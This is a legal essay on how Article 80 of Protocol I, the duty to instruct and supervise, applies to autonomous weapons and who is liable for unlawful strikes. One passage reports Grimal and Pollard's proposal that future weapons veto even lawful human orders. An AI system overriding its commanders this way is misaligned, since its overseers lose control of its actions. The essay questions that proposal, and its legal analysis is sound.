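# Article 80 of Protocol I and autonomous weapons: the state's duty to instruct and supervise, and who answers for unlawful strikes

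## When does a weapon "decide", and whom does the law of war address?

Article 80 of Protocol I, part of the international law of war, obliges states to take the measures needed to carry out the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, to give orders and instructions that ensure respect for these treaties, and to supervise their execution. Governments adopted the Protocol in 1977, when a soldier normally chose what a weapon would hit and mines were the main exception. Armed forces now also use guns, missiles and drones that pick out targets after someone has switched them on. This raises the legal questions of what the duty to instruct and supervise requires of a state that fields such weapons, and who is liable when one of them strikes unlawfully. Lawyers have published little on how Article 80 applies to these weapons, so most of the answers have to come from the article's wording and related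 rules. The answers also depend on what the weapon does and what people do before it acts.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, clearly explains how this works. Sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit its target profile. The target profile is the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target, such as the radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle.

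A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A landmine does, because its victim sets it off. So does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has defended US warships since 1980. Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, writes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the gun searches for, tracks and evaluates threats, and fires, with no input from its operator during the engagement.

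The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition as the ICRC, and in September 2026 a wider set of states agreed on their own description in the Group of Governmental Experts, a forum under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a blog post also by Sari on EJIL: Talk!, gives the wording. It covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without the operator intervening. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair called the text a working characterisation before the group adopted it, and explained that only capability counts, not the purpose of the design or the system's main function. A drone that a pilot normally steers would therefore fall within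 the description if it could also find and strike targets unaided.

Sari objects that the definition's boundaries remain unclear. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, while the final text requires only that they operate together. In a military network, one sensor may detect an object, a computer elsewhere may check it, and a third unit may fire. The parts that make up "the weapon" can then differ from one strike to the next. This makes it harder for a state to instruct its forces, since the instructions may have to cover equipment that nobody can list in advance.

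### One engagement, from target profile to strike

The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and homes in on radars, is a fairly simple case. Sari describes how it works in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post on the law-of-war blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy.

People do the first part of the work, some of it long before launch. They determine that active enemy air-defence radars are military objectives, meaning lawful targets. They compile a library of the signals these radars emit, which serves as the target profile, and set how closely a signal must match it before the weapon may attack. For each mission, a commander then chooses the area and period in which the munition may search, without needing intelligence on the location of any particular radar. The last human act is activation, which for the Harpy is the launch.

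From here on the munition operates on its own. Its receiver picks up radar emissions and its software compares them with the library. If the match reaches the required confidence, the munition dives on the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting.

At launch, the person responsible does not know which radar the Harpy will hit, when or where in the search area it will strike, or who will be nearby. The ICRC regards this uncertainty as what distinguishes autonomous weapons from others. Someone who fires a guided missile at a chosen building can examine the building first and say when it will be hit, whereas activating an autonomous weapon means approving a range of possible strikes, most of which will never happen. The interval between activation and attack may last seconds for a ship's gun and hours for a circling munition, and the situation can change throughout.

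A second difficulty is that sensor readings are physical facts, while "military objective" is a legal category, and the two coincide only for some targets. An air-defence radar is a military object by nature, and its signal identifies it. By contrast, the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a mode in which it learns what a type of target looks like before the mission and compares its camera images with what it has learned. As the Lieber Institute post points out, visible features then stand in for the legally relevant ones. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to attack utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, while civilians flee in the same trucks. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to ordinary service before the strike, so that it looks the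 same but no longer has a military role.

People are even harder to classify, because a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could attack people in any realistic combat situation without a serious risk of breaking the law, and it wants states to ban that use.

Most current uses of autonomous weapons are the easier cases. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and nearly always with an operator who watches in real time and can call off an attack. Mines are a long-standing exception. The ICRC also says these limits are loosening as militaries buy mobile, offensive weapons and widen the range of targets.

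### Decision-support systems and piloted drones

Autonomous weapons are often confused with decision-support systems, which are software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides on the attack. A well-known example is Project Maven, a US programme that runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for analysts. Sari distinguishes such software from autonomous weapons by physical effect, since its output is information and at least one human decision comes between that output and any use of force. Some systems leave the operator little to do except confirm what the computer suggests, which is a concern in its own right, but a person still commits force against a particular target.

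A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because its pilot sees a specific vehicle or building and releases the missile. This is true even if the pilot sits on another continent, or if other functions are automated, such as navigation or keeping a lock on a target that a person has already picked. The US Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

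A broad reading of "specific group" could leave few weapons within the definition, and the chair of the expert group tried to make the phrase more precise. If the people planning an attack have identified a particular enemy formation, a weapon they send against it falls outside the definition. If they specify only a class of objects, such as tanks, and the weapon determines which tanks to hit, it falls within the definition. The same aircraft can therefore fall inside or outside it. For example, a piloted drone becomes an autonomous weapon when its software can go on to find and strike objects of a given class after the radio link fails.

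### The treaties and the three rules on attack

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. They deal mainly with people who have fallen into enemy hands or can no longer fight, and contain little on how armies may choose targets. Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*) added detailed rules on attacks. It applies in international armed conflicts, which include wars between states and, under its first article, peoples' struggles against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes. States that have never joined it, such as Turkey, are still bound by the core rules on attack through customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice.

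The first of three rules, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They also may not target soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what was expected at the time of the attack, so civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a violation.

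Under the rule on precautions, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and must take feasible steps to spare civilians.

All three apply to autonomous weapons without any special clause. The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, so a strike by a machine that someone has activated is an attack.

### Who has to obey

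The law of war binds states, armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and human beings. The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a munition does neither in the legal sense. ICRC lawyers add that, in practice, the law works only through what people decide and do, because states and armed groups are abstractions. They object to speaking of a weapon's "decision" and hold that a human being always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

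"Decides" is harmless shorthand for a technical process in which software compares sensor readings with a stored profile and triggers the weapon when the match is good enough. The word gives the machine no legal status. A munition cannot join a treaty, owe compensation or stand trial. Diplomats who disagree about most other issues seem to accept this. In a report on remarks by the chair of the expert group, ThePrint, an Indian news site, described humanitarian law as placing obligations "on states and individuals, not on machines". The draft before the group in March 2026 ruled out transferring responsibility and accountability to machines, and Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign for a treaty against such weapons, welcomed the passage.

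The ICRC and Sari disagree about how much of the legal assessment people may delegate to a weapon. For the ICRC, judging whether an attack is lawful is a human task, and with an autonomous weapon it can only be done before or at activation. Users must therefore satisfy themselves by then that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, will comply with the law. Sari thinks this cannot be right, because at activation the weapon has not yet found a particular object to check. When the Harpy compares a signal with its library, it performs part of the verification that the law requires of its users, and in Sari's view nothing in the rule forbids them to delegate it. If a person had to make every legal determination before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

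Sari has the stronger argument on the facts of an engagement, since nobody can verify an object before a person or a machine has detected it. But this does not relieve anyone of their legal obligations, which Sari agrees rest on human beings throughout. Before the launch, a commander who delegates the check must have good grounds to expect that the weapon will perform it properly in that area, against those objects and on that day.

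### Two tracks of liability

An unlawful strike can lead to proceedings against individuals or against a party to the conflict. Part V of Protocol I, which opens with Article 80, contains provisions for both. Articles 85 to 87 cover the repression of breaches, failures to act and the duties of commanders, and Article 91 covers the responsibility of the parties to the conflict.

State responsibility is a state's liability for breaking international law. A claimant has to show that the conduct is legally the state's own (attribution) and that it violated a rule binding on that state. Attribution is usually easy to show for regular forces, because under Article 91 a party to the conflict answers for all acts of the members of its armed forces. The claimant does not have to name the soldier who made the mistake. The remedy is compensation or another form of reparation.

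Criminal liability attaches to a person. The prosecutor must link a named defendant to a defined crime and prove the mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or other state of mind the crime requires. Under Article 85, for instance, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach only if the attacker acts wilfully.

Suppose an officer activates a weapon whose target profile describes enemy troop carriers, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. Another section of the same headquarters had reports of civilian traffic on that road but never passed them on. The ICRC's paper treats such an attack as indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if the attacker could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. The claim against the state looks strong, because everyone involved belonged to its armed forces and the headquarters as a whole had the information. But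 the prosecution of the officer may well fail, because the officer believed the road was empty and a criminal court cannot combine what several people separately knew to establish one person's guilty mind.

There can also be a defendant but no responsible state, as when a fighter in an armed group that acts for no state commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon. In other cases, a criminal court may convict a commander while the claim against the commander's state is never heard, because the International Court of Justice can judge a state only with that state's consent. And if the weapon hits an enemy radar and kills two people nearby, it may be that no person or state is responsible, because the attack can be lawful if the attackers took the required precautions and the harm they expected was not excessive.

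Article 80 concerns the responsibility of the state. A government that fails to instruct or supervise its forces breaks the treaty, but that failure is not in itself a crime by any official. In the case of the bus, Article 80 would give the claimant a second argument against the state, based on what orders the headquarters had received and whether anyone checked that it followed them.

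## What does Article 80 require, and which states are bound?

The claimant in the case of the bus would have to base that second argument on very little text. Article 80 has two sentences, totalling fewer than sixty words in English. They define no terms and do not mention weapons. Commentators have also written little about the article. *New Rules for Victims of Armed Conflicts* (Bothe, Partsch and Solf, 1982) reaches Article 80 on page 490 and the next article on page 492, but devotes thirteen pages to precautions in attack. The meaning of Article 80 has to come mostly from its wording, the surrounding articles and the draft on which governments worked.

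### Necessary measures, without delay

Paragraph 1 requires the High Contracting Parties and the parties to the conflict to take "all necessary measures", "without delay", to carry out their obligations under the Conventions and the Protocol. A High Contracting Party is a state that has joined the treaty, whether or not it is at war.

The paragraph does not list the measures, which depend on the obligation the state has to carry out. If attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, their government must give them the means to do so, such as intelligence staff, communications, rules and money. For the Harpy, the same reasoning, which is a short inference from the wording, would cover compiling and updating the signal library, because nobody can use the munition lawfully with a bad library.

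The drafters used a stricter word in Article 80, "necessary", than in some other articles. Article 77 requires "all feasible measures" to keep children under fifteen out of the fighting, and Article 66 requires states only to "endeavour" to make civil defence staff identifiable. When Canada joined in 1990, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones, and named six articles that it would read in this way. The Dutch government's register for the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* reproduces the declaration. Article 80 is not one of the six, because it does not contain the word "feasible". A government that fielded a weapon before it could afford to train the operators therefore could not use a feasibility clause in Article 80 as an excuse.

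Paragraph 1 also requires measures that are necessary, not measures that the state concerned considers necessary, so another government or a court may disagree with a defence ministry about what a weapon required. Still, a state has to take only those measures without which it could not meet its obligations.

"Without delay" sets no deadline, but it does rule out changing how a weapon recognises targets and rewriting the instructions for its users only months later. States may be tempted to do this when the weapon runs on software.

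### Orders, instructions and supervision

Paragraph 2 requires the same parties to give "orders and instructions" to ensure observance of the treaties, and to "supervise their execution".

In ordinary military usage, an order tells particular people what to do in a particular operation, while an instruction can be a standing rule. Article 80 does not distinguish between them, and a field manual, rules of engagement and a mission order would all fit. Their purpose matters more than their form, since they must be able to secure observance of the law of war. A general reminder to obey that law would hardly meet this standard for someone who has to choose an autonomous weapon's signal library, search area and time limit.

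The article does not define "supervise" either, but the word occurs elsewhere in the Protocol. Article 75 places detained women under the "immediate supervision" of women. Article 80 omits "immediate", which suggests that it does not require a supervisor at every soldier's side or a separate approval for every act. Article 66 requires states to supervise the display of the civil defence sign and also to prevent and repress its misuse, so the drafters evidently regarded supervision as distinct from prevention and punishment. In its natural meaning, the duty to supervise requires a government to keep track of what its forces do and be able to step in.

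### Whose execution?

The word "their" in "shall supervise their execution" is grammatically ambiguous. Governments may have to supervise the execution of the orders and instructions they give, or the execution of the Conventions and the Protocol.

On balance, the context favours reading "their execution" in paragraph 2 as execution of the treaties rather than of the "orders and instructions". The words "the Conventions and this Protocol" stand closer to "their", and in this part of the treaty "execution" regularly means carrying out the treaties. Part V is headed "Execution of the Conventions and of this Protocol", and paragraph 1 concerns the execution of obligations. Article 5 also links supervision with implementation of the treaties, although the supervisors there are Protecting Powers, neutral states that look after the interests of a party to the conflict. The other reading has some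 support, because people ordinarily speak of executing an order, and "orders and instructions" are the object of the first verb in the sentence. On that reading, paragraph 2 describes one continuous task, in which a government tells its forces what to do and checks that they do it.

Whether "their" refers to the orders or the treaties makes little difference with a rifle. A soldier who obeys orders to fire only at enemy combatants also observes the treaty. But a strike by an autonomous weapon can be unlawful even when everyone follows orders. Suppose a headquarters allows a unit to launch circling munitions only inside a marked zone, with an approved signal library and for no more than an hour. The unit complies fully, but one munition dives on a civilian airport's radar because its signal resembles one in the library. Officers who checked the zone, the library and the time limit have done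 what paragraph 2 requires if "their" refers to the orders. If it refers to the treaties, they must also find out what the munition hit and whether the attack was lawful.

Under both readings, a headquarters that learns of the mistake must change its orders, because they no longer ensure observance and paragraph 1 requires it to take the necessary measures. But only the reading that refers to the treaties clearly obliges a state to look for unlawful strikes by weapons whose users followed all their instructions.

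### From Hague to Geneva

The idea that governments must instruct their armies is as old as the first Geneva Convention, a treaty of ten articles adopted in 1864. It left implementation to the commanders-in-chief, who had to follow their governments' instructions. Article 1 of Hague Convention IV of 1907, on land warfare, required the states themselves to issue instructions to their "armed land forces" that conformed to the regulations annexed to the convention, but it did not require anyone to check whether the troops complied.

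Article 80 is based on Article 70 of a draft that the ICRC sent to governments in 1973, after two sessions of discussion with government experts. The commentary in the ICRC's *Draft Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions of August 12, 1949* (1973) derives paragraph 2 from the Hague article and describes the paragraph as complementary to common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions. Under common Article 1, states undertake to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them in all circumstances. Article 80 names some of the means that a government must use to do this.

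The draft went beyond its 1907 Hague model by covering all the armed forces, not only those on land, and by adding a duty to supervise. In its commentary, the ICRC reported that most of the experts favoured the provision. It did not explain the supervision clause, although this was the largest change from 1907, or say how closely a state must supervise its forces.

Paragraph 1 instead came from a proposal by several experts for an article to stop states from delaying compliance with certain listed provisions for political or other gain. The ICRC thought that common Article 1 and the general principle that states must keep their treaties in good faith already required prompt performance. It included the provision anyway and extended it to all obligations under the Conventions and the Protocol.

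Governments then negotiated the draft in Geneva from 1974 to 1977 and changed it in several places. They removed a phrase from paragraph 2 that described states as "acting through their military or civilian authorities". The omission probably changes nothing, because a state can act only through its authorities and the duty falls on the state as a whole. It matters for autonomous weapons that the duty covers civilian authorities too, because a civilian procurement office may decide how a weapon recognises targets years before any commander receives it.

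The delegates also cut the end of paragraph 1, which would have barred states from relying on "special circumstances" or on the possible advantages of postponement. The cut gives a government at war only a weak argument that emergencies excuse delay, for instance when it rushes a new drone to the front before instructions are ready. The final text keeps "without delay" and contains no exception for emergencies, and states undertake in Article 1 to respect the Protocol "in all circumstances".

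Finally, they added "the Parties to the conflict" to both paragraphs of Article 80. This extended the duty beyond states, because a liberation movement can accept the Protocol by a declaration under Article 96. The Polisario Front did so in 2015 for its conflict with Morocco over Western Sahara. If it used autonomous weapons in that conflict, it would have to instruct and supervise its fighters as a state must.

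Commentaries by people who took part in the negotiations can help with such questions but cannot settle them. Most contributors to the ICRC's later commentary (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, eds., 1987) had belonged to the ICRC's delegation at the conference. Their commentary is scholarly and well informed, but it is not an interpretation that governments agreed to.

### Effort or outcome?

Article 80 contains both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. A state breaches an obligation of result whenever the required outcome does not occur, but it can meet an obligation of conduct by making a proper effort, even if the harm happens.

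The duty to give orders is one of result, so a government that has not issued orders dealing with the weapon has not met it, even if it sincerely intends to issue them later. The duty to take a measure under paragraph 1 is also one of result once it is clear that the state could not meet its obligations without that measure.

In Article 80, the phrase "to ensure observance" describes the purpose of the orders a state must give, so a violation does not by itself prove that the state failed to give the right ones. By contrast, Article 82 says the states themselves "shall ensure" that legal advisers are available. If every unlawful act by a soldier broke the duty to give orders, the supervision clause would add almost nothing, and there would be little need for Article 91, which covers the parties' responsibility for their forces.

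Supervision is mainly an obligation of conduct. A state breaches it if its monitoring post exists only on an organisation chart, even if no civilian is harmed. A state that supervises its weapons properly but misses a malfunction has not breached Article 80 for that reason alone, although it may be liable for a resulting strike under other rules. The law of state responsibility governs how much effort is enough in a particular case.

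### Does the duty begin before the war?

Under Article 3, the Protocol applies from the beginning of an armed conflict or occupation, except for provisions that are "applicable at all times". The article does not list these provisions. Article 82 on legal advisers and Article 83 on teaching the treaties to troops both mention peacetime or "all times". Article 80 does not, so a government could argue that the drafters did not mean it to apply in peacetime.

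The argument that Article 80 applies in peacetime is stronger. If the article applied only once fighting began, the drafters would have had little reason to name the High Contracting Parties alongside the parties to the conflict. "Without delay" would also be hard to comply with, since no army can write instructions, train its operators and test a signal library on the first day of a war. The 1973 draft set a six-month wait between a state's ratification and the date on which the treaty would bind it. According to the ICRC, this gave states time to take the legislative and administrative steps that their new obligations would require. Allowing that time would make little sense if states could wait for a war before taking those steps.

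*Implementation of the Protocols* (1980), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, supports this view in general terms. It identifies two kinds of provision that may require measures as soon as a state joins. Some impose a standing obligation, with Article 83 as the example. Others need domestic laws or regulations, or early practical action, so that they will work when needed. The extract does not mention Article 80, but the measures Article 80 requires are often of this kind.

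Most of the important choices about an autonomous weapon are made early. Engineers and officers may define the target profile long before a conflict, and a commander who receives the weapon in wartime may be unable to change it. If Article 80 applied only once fighting began, it would come too late for many of the decisions that determine what the weapon will hit.

### The parties

The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* listed 175 parties in June 2025. The Dutch treaty register includes China, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom among the parties that have made declarations. Russia is also a party, so Article 80 binds both sides in the war in Ukraine, where increasingly autonomous drones are in use.

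Many governments qualified their consent to the Protocol, especially on the rules about attacks. Algeria, Australia, Austria, Belgium and Canada, for example, declared that decisions depend on the circumstances or the information available at the time. None of these five attached a condition to Article 80.

The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the Protocol in December 1977 and never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The Wire, an Indian news site, suggests that India has stayed out mainly because the 1977 Protocols widened the scope of the law, and also mentions domestic politics and the burden of new obligations.

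The Harpy and the SPICE-250 come from Israel and the Phalanx from the United States, and neither country has accepted Article 80. The article still applies when the armed forces of a state that has accepted it use these weapons. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s, and British warships carry the Phalanx, so China and Britain must give orders for these weapons and supervise how those orders are carried out.

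Article 80 is a poor basis for arguing that the seller's government also has a duty to act if the buyer misuses the weapon, because no government can give orders to another country's army. Common Article 1 is a better basis. *Measures available to States for fulfilling their obligation to ensure respect*, another article in the ICRC's journal, assumes that every party to the Conventions ought to act with regard to any other party. The United States disputes that common Article 1 creates such a legal duty. Those who accept the duty can ask more of an exporter than Article 80 requires.

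The Protocol does not bind a party in every international war. If the party's enemy has not joined, Article 96 makes the Protocol binding between them only if the enemy accepts and applies it. Once the Protocol applies, however, each side must keep supervising its forces even if the other stops. The ICRC makes the same point about common Article 1, citing a 2000 trial judgment in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that humanitarian law creates obligations towards the international community as a whole, not only between two states.

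### The United States and other states outside the Protocol

A state that has not joined Protocol I may still have similar duties under customary law. Sandoz, in *Commentary*, a reply to critics of the Protocols, warns that nobody can simply say that the Protocols are or are not custom. One has to consider each rule separately, and for Article 80 that means considering the duty to instruct apart from the duty to supervise.

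President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that he would not submit Protocol I for its consent. In a speech that year, Michael Matheson, then deputy legal adviser at the State Department, listed the principles in the Protocol that the United States supported. One was that states should take all necessary measures to implement humanitarian law without delay, which corresponds closely to paragraph 1 of Article 80. Matheson also backed legal advisers for commanders and the study of the law in military training, but did not mention a duty to supervise. Nobody can therefore cite the speech as American acceptance of the supervision clause, though it did not reject the clause either, and a government that supports all necessary measures may well regard supervision as one of them. Matheson also did not claim that every principle he listed was already law, since the United States only hoped that some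 of them would become custom.

The United States does have older treaty obligations. It ratified Hague Convention IV in 1909, so it must issue its land forces instructions that conform to the Hague Regulations. That obligation covers an army unit with an autonomous weapon, but not the crew of a destroyer with a Phalanx. The United States is also a party to the four Geneva Conventions, including common Article 1. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to respect the Conventions and ensure respect for them, and that this duty came from the general principles of humanitarian law as well as from the treaties. On that view, the duty also binds Israel, India and Turkey.

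Rule 139 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law is the closest customary counterpart to Article 80. It requires each party to a conflict to respect humanitarian law and to ensure that its armed forces respect it. The duty also covers other persons and groups that in fact act on the party's instructions or under its direction or control, such as a militia that flies armed drones for a government. Rule 139 describes the people concerned more precisely than Article 80 does. However, the rule itself does not mention orders or supervision, and it is less useful for peacetime duties because it addresses only parties to a conflict.

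A government could hardly ensure respect by forces whose conduct it never examined, so Rule 139 implies some supervision. But an implied duty is easier to dispute than a written one. In a case against a state outside the Protocol, a claimant could argue with some confidence that the state had to instruct the users of its autonomous weapons. The claimant would need more support, from practice or from other rules, to argue that the state had to monitor what the weapons did.

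### Conflicts inside a state

Most civil wars fall outside Protocol I. Protocol II covers certain conflicts between a government and organised armed groups, and its 1973 draft also had an article on execution. Draft Article 36 would have required each party to the conflict, including rebels, to take measures to ensure observance by its "military and civilian agents and persons subject to its authority". The ICRC's examples of such measures included instructions to the armed forces, disciplinary rules and supervision of the use of the red cross emblem.

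The final Protocol II omitted the article. The contents list in Bothe and colleagues shows 28 articles, including one on making the treaty known, but no counterpart to Article 80. A government that sends autonomous weapons against rebels on its own territory therefore has no written duty under either Protocol to supervise their use in that conflict.

A state that uses an autonomous weapon in a civil war is still bound by some rules. Common Article 3, which sets minimum standards for civil wars, is part of the Conventions that states must respect in all circumstances, and the court in *Nicaragua* applied the duty to ensure respect in connection with a conflict between a government and an armed group. The ICRC study presents Rule 139 as applying in both international and civil wars, to armed groups as well as states. In practice, an army seldom keeps separate instructions for foreign and civil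 wars, so a party to Protocol I that has prepared its forces for an autonomous weapon as Article 80 requires will normally have the same orders and monitoring arrangements in place when it uses the weapon at home.

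## Who receives the orders when software selects the target?

An order needs a recipient who can understand and obey it. When an infantry company attacks, the soldiers who receive the orders also choose what to shoot at, so an instruction to spare civilians reaches everyone who could break it. The operators of an autonomous weapon can receive the same instruction, but the software that selects the target cannot understand it.

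Article 80 can be read in two ways when software selects the target. On one reading, the weapon is a tool, and orders go only to the people who buy, test, configure and activate it. On the other, the program and mission settings are themselves instructions, and the state must ensure that they embody the law of war. Writers on Article 80 have barely addressed the question, so the choice depends mainly on the article's text.

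### Orders to people or instructions in code

Paragraph 2 does not specify who must receive the orders, although its 1907 Hague predecessor named the armed land forces. The surrounding articles of Protocol I also imply that the recipients are human. Article 82 refers to the instruction "to be given to the armed forces". Article 43 requires those forces to have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war, and discipline has no effect on a computer program.

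Recent national documents also treat command as passing between people. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells US military and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals". Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), nobody can transfer accountability to a technology. Neither document interprets Article 80, but both are consistent with the view that the weapon is a tool.

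The case for treating code as an instruction starts from ordinary language, since programmers call lines of code instructions. A commander who enters a search area into a munition also does much the same as one who gives a patrol its boundaries. In *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cherry and Johnson, two US officers, compare a platoon of Marines, which can choose how to carry out its mission within its orders and the rules of engagement, to a self-driving car, which has comparable freedom within programmed limits. They conclude that both are under command and control, and that autonomous weapons are too.

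The comparison works for limits of space and time, but less well for judgement. Marines ordered to attack a barracks can stop if they find a school there, because they know what the order was for, whereas a weapon has only its sensor readings and its target profile. Trained software is a further problem for the code reading. A person chose the search area, but nobody wrote the numbers an image recogniser uses to tell a tank from a tractor. They come from training on examples, and it would be a stretch to call them instructions from the state. The code reading could also let a careless government claim that it gave instructions by programming the weapon, even if it never told the operators where not to use it.

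Paragraph 1 makes it largely unnecessary to read "instructions" in paragraph 2 as including code. If a state cannot meet its obligations without properly designed software, designing it properly is a "necessary measure", whether or not software counts as an instruction. The better interpretation is therefore that paragraph 2 requires orders to people and paragraph 1 covers the weapon's program and settings. The choice of interpretation may still affect how a claimant argues a case about software that a private company wrote. If code is an instruction, the program arguably becomes the state's own instruction as soon as its forces adopt it. If the weapon is instead treated as a tool, the claimant has to identify a measure the state failed to take, such as testing the program before use.

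Under either reading, many limits appear both in an order and as a setting in the weapon, and somebody has to check that the two match. If an order forbids attacks after six in the evening but the munition's clock is set to another time zone, the munition could still attack after six.

### Should the weapon be able to refuse?

Soldiers must disobey an order that is manifestly unlawful. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard argue that future machines should do the same. One of their examples is a ballistic missile that rechecks its target before impact, finds that the target is next to a hospital, and turns away or destroys itself. They argue that a machine able to make such an assessment must also be able to refuse, and that the duty to take feasible precautions will sometimes oblige commanders to use such a machine. They accept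 that a commander with only a few of these weapons may keep them for another attack.

Under their proposed "robot rules of engagement", several independent systems would each check one aspect of an order, and the machine would reject even a lawful order if it found that the human had made a mistake or was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. The proposal is based on a prediction that such machines will be capable enough to count, at first sight, as conscious.

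The missile example does not depend on that prediction, because a missile that turns away from a hospital is applying an abort condition that people chose, much as the Harpy breaks off when a radar stops emitting. The state can require such a condition, test it and include it in the orders without deciding whether a machine can refuse anything.

A veto over lawful orders is riskier, because a mistaken refusal could leave troops without protection and their commander might learn of it too late. Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects the pilot's errors. They acknowledge that airlines had to ground the Boeing 737 Max in 2019 because its anti-stall system malfunctioned. An override therefore needs to be tested as thoroughly as the rest of the weapon.

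Operators must still refuse unlawful orders even when the weapon can abort an attack itself. They may be tempted to launch in a doubtful case and rely on the software to stop the attack, so their orders should forbid this.

### Orders written before the weapon acts

People cannot deliberate over each strike if a weapon acts within seconds, waits for weeks or operates in a swarm. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders deliberate beforehand and use an "advance control directive", which would set out what an autonomous system may do once it acts without them. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

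They would prepare by working with the system in training, trials and simulation. The simulation would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one to keep their attention. It would break a swarm's behaviour into parts that a person could follow. Devitt proposes this method but does not specify the legal limits that a directive should contain.

The medical analogy has weaknesses. Patients accept risks to their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk. A doctor can also see when a care directive does not fit the case. Devitt describes the control directive as a kind of contract between humans and machines, but a machine cannot promise anything. The idea is more useful for Article 80 if the directive is an order from a commander to a unit, with the weapon's settings derived from it.

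In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe how software could enforce such an order, promoting a system of their own design. A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with machine-readable rules. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and what notice it requires. A chip in the vehicle tests every manoeuvre against the rules, even when the radio link is down. The vehicle may act only within the area, period and target class set in the plan.

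Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Weapons are the harder case because, although a chip can easily compare a position with a boundary, no rule of that kind can determine whether a bus is still carrying troops. Commanders have to deal with that uncertainty mainly by choosing where and when to use the weapon.

### What the orders would have to contain

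Orders under Article 80 are meant to ensure observance, so they must cover the choices that determine what the weapon will hit, even though the article does not list what an adequate order contains. In the earlier example of the munition that struck an airport's radar, nobody had asked whether the approved signal library was safe to use in the approved zone.

The order should therefore approve target profiles for particular places and periods. A library of profiles that works well over open sea may be dangerous near an airport. For each mission, the order should state the version of the library, the confidence level required before the weapon may attack, the boundaries of the search area and the time permission ends. It should also list civilian objects known to resemble the target.

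The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Asking the operator requires a working link, so the order must also specify what the weapon does if the link fails. If the target profile is reliable only while someone is watching, the weapon should then stop attacking. The weapon's sensors will not detect some reasons to abort, such as a ceasefire or a report of refugees on the road, so the order must specify who passes on that news and who acts on it.

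The order should say who may activate the weapon and what that person must check first. In the bus case, an order requiring approval from the section that had the reports of civilian traffic might have prevented the attack.

The order must also control changes to the software. A technician who lowers the confidence threshold changes what the weapon will attack just as much as a commander who enlarges its search area, and a manufacturer that sends an update may do the same. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A similar rule should apply to the state's own troops.

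Finally, the order should require a report after every activation, with the software version, the settings, the person responsible and whatever the weapon is known to have hit. It should also require an immediate report if the weapon attacks something unexpected. Monitoring the weapon after activation is part of supervision, but the state has to arrange for the records before launch, because nobody can recover data that the weapon never stored.

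Existing manuals may need rewriting too. A German manual quoted by Grimal and Pollard requires every responsible military leader to verify the military nature of an objective before engaging it. An officer who launches a Harpy cannot do this for a radar the munition has not yet found. A US naval handbook is easier to apply because it requires only reasonable precautions. If Germany fielded such a weapon, it would have to explain whether approving the signal library counts as part of the verification, because otherwise its commanders could not obey the instruction.

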